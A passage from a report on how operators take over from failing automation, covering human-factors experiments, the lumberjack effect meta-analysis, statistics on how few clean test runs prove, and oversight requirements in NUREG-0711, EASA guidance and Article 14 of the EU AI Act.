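| Wrongful takeovers | Count changes of control that experts judge needless | How much harm each one did |
| Missed takeovers | Stage events that require a change of control, and count those that bring none | Events that nobody thought to stage |

Missed takeovers are the hardest to find in ordinary records, because nothing happens when one occurs.

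A small test may not include any slow crews. With 20 crews, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them comes from the slowest 5 percent of all crews. It takes 59 crews to bring that chance below 5 percent. Analysts should also treat a crew that never takes over as late. Leaving it out because it has no takeover time would remove the worst result and make the average look better.

### Experiments on failed automation

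Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. People with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from doing the task to watching it, and found that people lost less awareness when they kept more control.

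*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the largest slowdown was in a group using what Endsley and Kiris called a "consensual" expert system. This suggests that asking for an operator's approval may not be enough to keep them involved.

Manzey and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controls conditions such as oxygen and cabin pressure by itself until something breaks. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed faults during the middle three blocks, and worked by hand in the first and last. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned all the students that it could be wrong.

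| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault, with a correct aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Control of the system by hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Also recommended actions | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Also carried them out, once approved | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse than at the start |

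Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The differences among five, six and seven students are too small to show which aid misled students most.

The click records show that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some had looked at the readings without taking them in. They investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students and concluded that people can follow bad advice because they skip checks, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the readings without paying attention. They also found that one failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a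 run of correct advice did.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had used an earlier version of the same simulation and reached a different conclusion about high automation. Their support system failed completely in 10 percent of trials. When it did, people's fault-finding slowed more if the system had only been giving advice than if it had also been carrying out the repairs. This may be because people who did not have to carry out repairs had used the time to study the fault, as records of what they looked at suggested.

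Part of the disagreement probably comes from a small difference in design. In Manzey's experiment, approving the diagnosis quickly finished the job, so operators using the most automated aid had a reason to hurry. Manzey and colleagues note that in the earlier study the most automated version waited a fixed time for a veto. Nobody could shorten the wait, so people may have spent it reading. If so, a veto period can give operators time to think as well as to object, provided they have little else to do.

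The experiments also measured different skills. Manzey's students did not get worse at diagnosis after using any of the aids, but in the most automated group, the skill of holding the oxygen level steady by hand suffered after two hours without practice. The students were still learning the task, so this looks more like missed practice than the decay of an established skill, and experienced operators might be less affected.

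### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to try to settle the question. They ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and correlated that ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means a result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
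|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. The gain in routine work is fairly solid, but the loss at failure is less certain. Of the nine experiments that measured it, five found worse performance with more automation, three found no clear relationship and one found the opposite. Two of the five came from Manzey's group, which also took part in the meta-analysis. Excluding those two experiments shrinks the average from −0.34 to −0.17.

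A rank correlation also cannot show that performance is worst at the middle level of automation, the pattern Lorenz and colleagues reported. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people at various levels with several failures, and their correlation for performance after a breakdown is close to zero. That could mean the level made no difference, or that its effect went up and down across the levels.

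The meta-analysis offers only thin evidence for a more specific finding it is often cited for, that the danger lies in moving from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action. Across six experiments that included this move, its correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured such performance, and both were by Manzey's group. In the one described above, students who had received recommendations controlled the system afterwards as well as students who had received only a diagnosis. Performance dropped only when the aid also carried out the actions. Keeping people involved in choosing actions may still be good advice.

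Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected that hardly any of the 18 experiments used professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then reported a test with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, and a relief valve sometimes failed to close. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with the valve, and their situation awareness improved on one measure.

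Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve had failed and the automation had not. An aid that keeps working might well help people to handle a broken valve. They also objected that:

- the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off
- the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were
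- operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did rise with more automation
- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

The reply is right that this study did not test failed automation. It tested whether operators who rely on automated procedures get worse at handling faults in the plant itself, which plant designers want to know. It found that they do not, but with eight crews per condition, that finding is only tentative. How professionals perform when the automation itself fails is still largely an open question, and designers should not rely on results from students to answer it.

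### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a design goes through 60 test runs and every takeover succeeds. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent, so 60 clean runs are still compatible with one failure in every 20 or so takeovers. A handy approximation, at 95 percent confidence, is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

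| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Even these figures hold only if the runs are independent. If ten crews do six runs each and the runs of any one crew tend to turn out alike (a correlation of 0.3, for illustration), the 60 runs carry roughly as much information as 24 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 12 percent. The problem is worse for surprise tests, because a crew that has met one staged failure will be looking for the next. Strictly, each surprise test needs a new crew, so 3,000 tests would need 3,000 crews.

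A plant can test the equipment's and the operators' shares of a handover separately. Testing the equipment's share doesn't require surprising anyone, so engineers can run it thousands of times against simulated or recorded data. All 1,670 automatic pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests succeeded, which rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 under the conditions of those tests. For the operators' share, a serious test programme could support an assumed failure rate of 1 in 10, but not 1 in 1,000.

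Routine training can supply more data. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, a database of how crews handle training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices. The training records cover many working operators, but crews in a training simulator expect something to go wrong.

### Testing with modelled operators

Another way to deal with the shortage of crews is to simulate the operators too, as the tube-rupture study did when it compared levels of automation. A computer can run a million takeovers overnight, including combinations of faults that no test programme with real crews could cover.

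The precision of a simulated result can be misleading. In the reactor example, with 20 minutes available, a median response of 12 minutes and a spread of 0.5, a million simulated runs would precisely estimate the share of late responses at about 15 percent. But if the median came from timing ten real crews, its plausible range would be about 8.8 to 16.4 minutes, and the share of late responses could be anywhere from 5 to 34 percent. Narrowing these ranges would require timing more crews rather than running more simulations.

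Modelled operators also do only what they are programmed to do. Before the click records were available, few modellers would have included an operator who opens every relevant reading and still approves the wrong diagnosis. Simulation is more useful for finding the scenarios where a small change in response time matters most. Real crews are scarce, so they should be used to test those scenarios.

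### What assessors ask for

In nuclear power, NRC reviewers use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, third revision, 2012). It is guidance, not a regulation, but an applicant who departs from it can expect to explain why. It calls for validating the complete control room by having crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator, including some with degraded instruments and displays. The validation measures plant performance and the crew's task performance, situation awareness and workload.

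NUREG-0711 is particularly good on how to avoid unintentionally biasing a test. It warns against using participants from the design organisation, picking unusually good crews, and choosing scenarios that are easy to run or that follow a textbook accident.

EASA's concept paper on AI, whose second issue appeared in 2024, distinguishes AI that assists a person from human-AI teaming. It divides teaming into cooperation, where the AI carries out set tasks towards the person's goal, and collaboration, where the person and the AI share a goal and adjust the division of work as they go. Applicants should show, among other things, that the system supports a shared picture of the situation and can ask the person to cross-check a decision. The paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which would not be binding until adopted.

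Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it is the least specific of the three. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article sets no takeover time and no pass mark, so someone reading it carelessly might accept a stop button that nobody could reach in time. Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the article's legal meaning was not yet clear.

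The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heat or water, but its direct requirements mostly do not apply to aircraft. Aviation rules are to take those requirements into account instead. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to most systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an assessor has to confirm which date governs a particular system. A plant that waits for the deadline will lose the chance to record how its operators performed before automation.

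### Warning signs in service

Overrides are the easiest sign to count. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals a month and operators normally override 20 of them. Chance alone would keep most months between 11 and 29, so a month with 35 needs an explanation. The plant may have changed in a way that makes the proposals worse, or one shift may have stopped trusting them. A fall to nearly zero should also be investigated, because the proposals may have improved or nobody may be reading them.

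Approval times help show whether operators reviewed a proposal before approving it. If careful reviewers in the simulator never needed less than 15 seconds to check a proposal, an operator who approved one after four seconds did not review it. A slow approval doesn't prove that a review took place, since an operator can take a minute to press the button without having thought about it. Logging which screens the operator opened is not enough either, because 11 of the 18 misled students would have passed that test. A better check is to slip a few flawed proposals into simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch.

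When operators switch off an alarm, it is often because it really does give too many false alarms. But a time budget may rely on that alarm as the first cue, and without it the minute allowed for detection has no basis. The record should show who disabled the alarm, why, and when it comes back on.

Under the FAA's standard, a system must not rely so much on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or run the system by hand. Complying with this requires a record of each operator's manual practice. If ten operators take manual control 60 times in a quarter, the average is six each, even if three of them account for all 60 and the other seven have had no practice that quarter. Any of those seven may be on shift when the controller fails.
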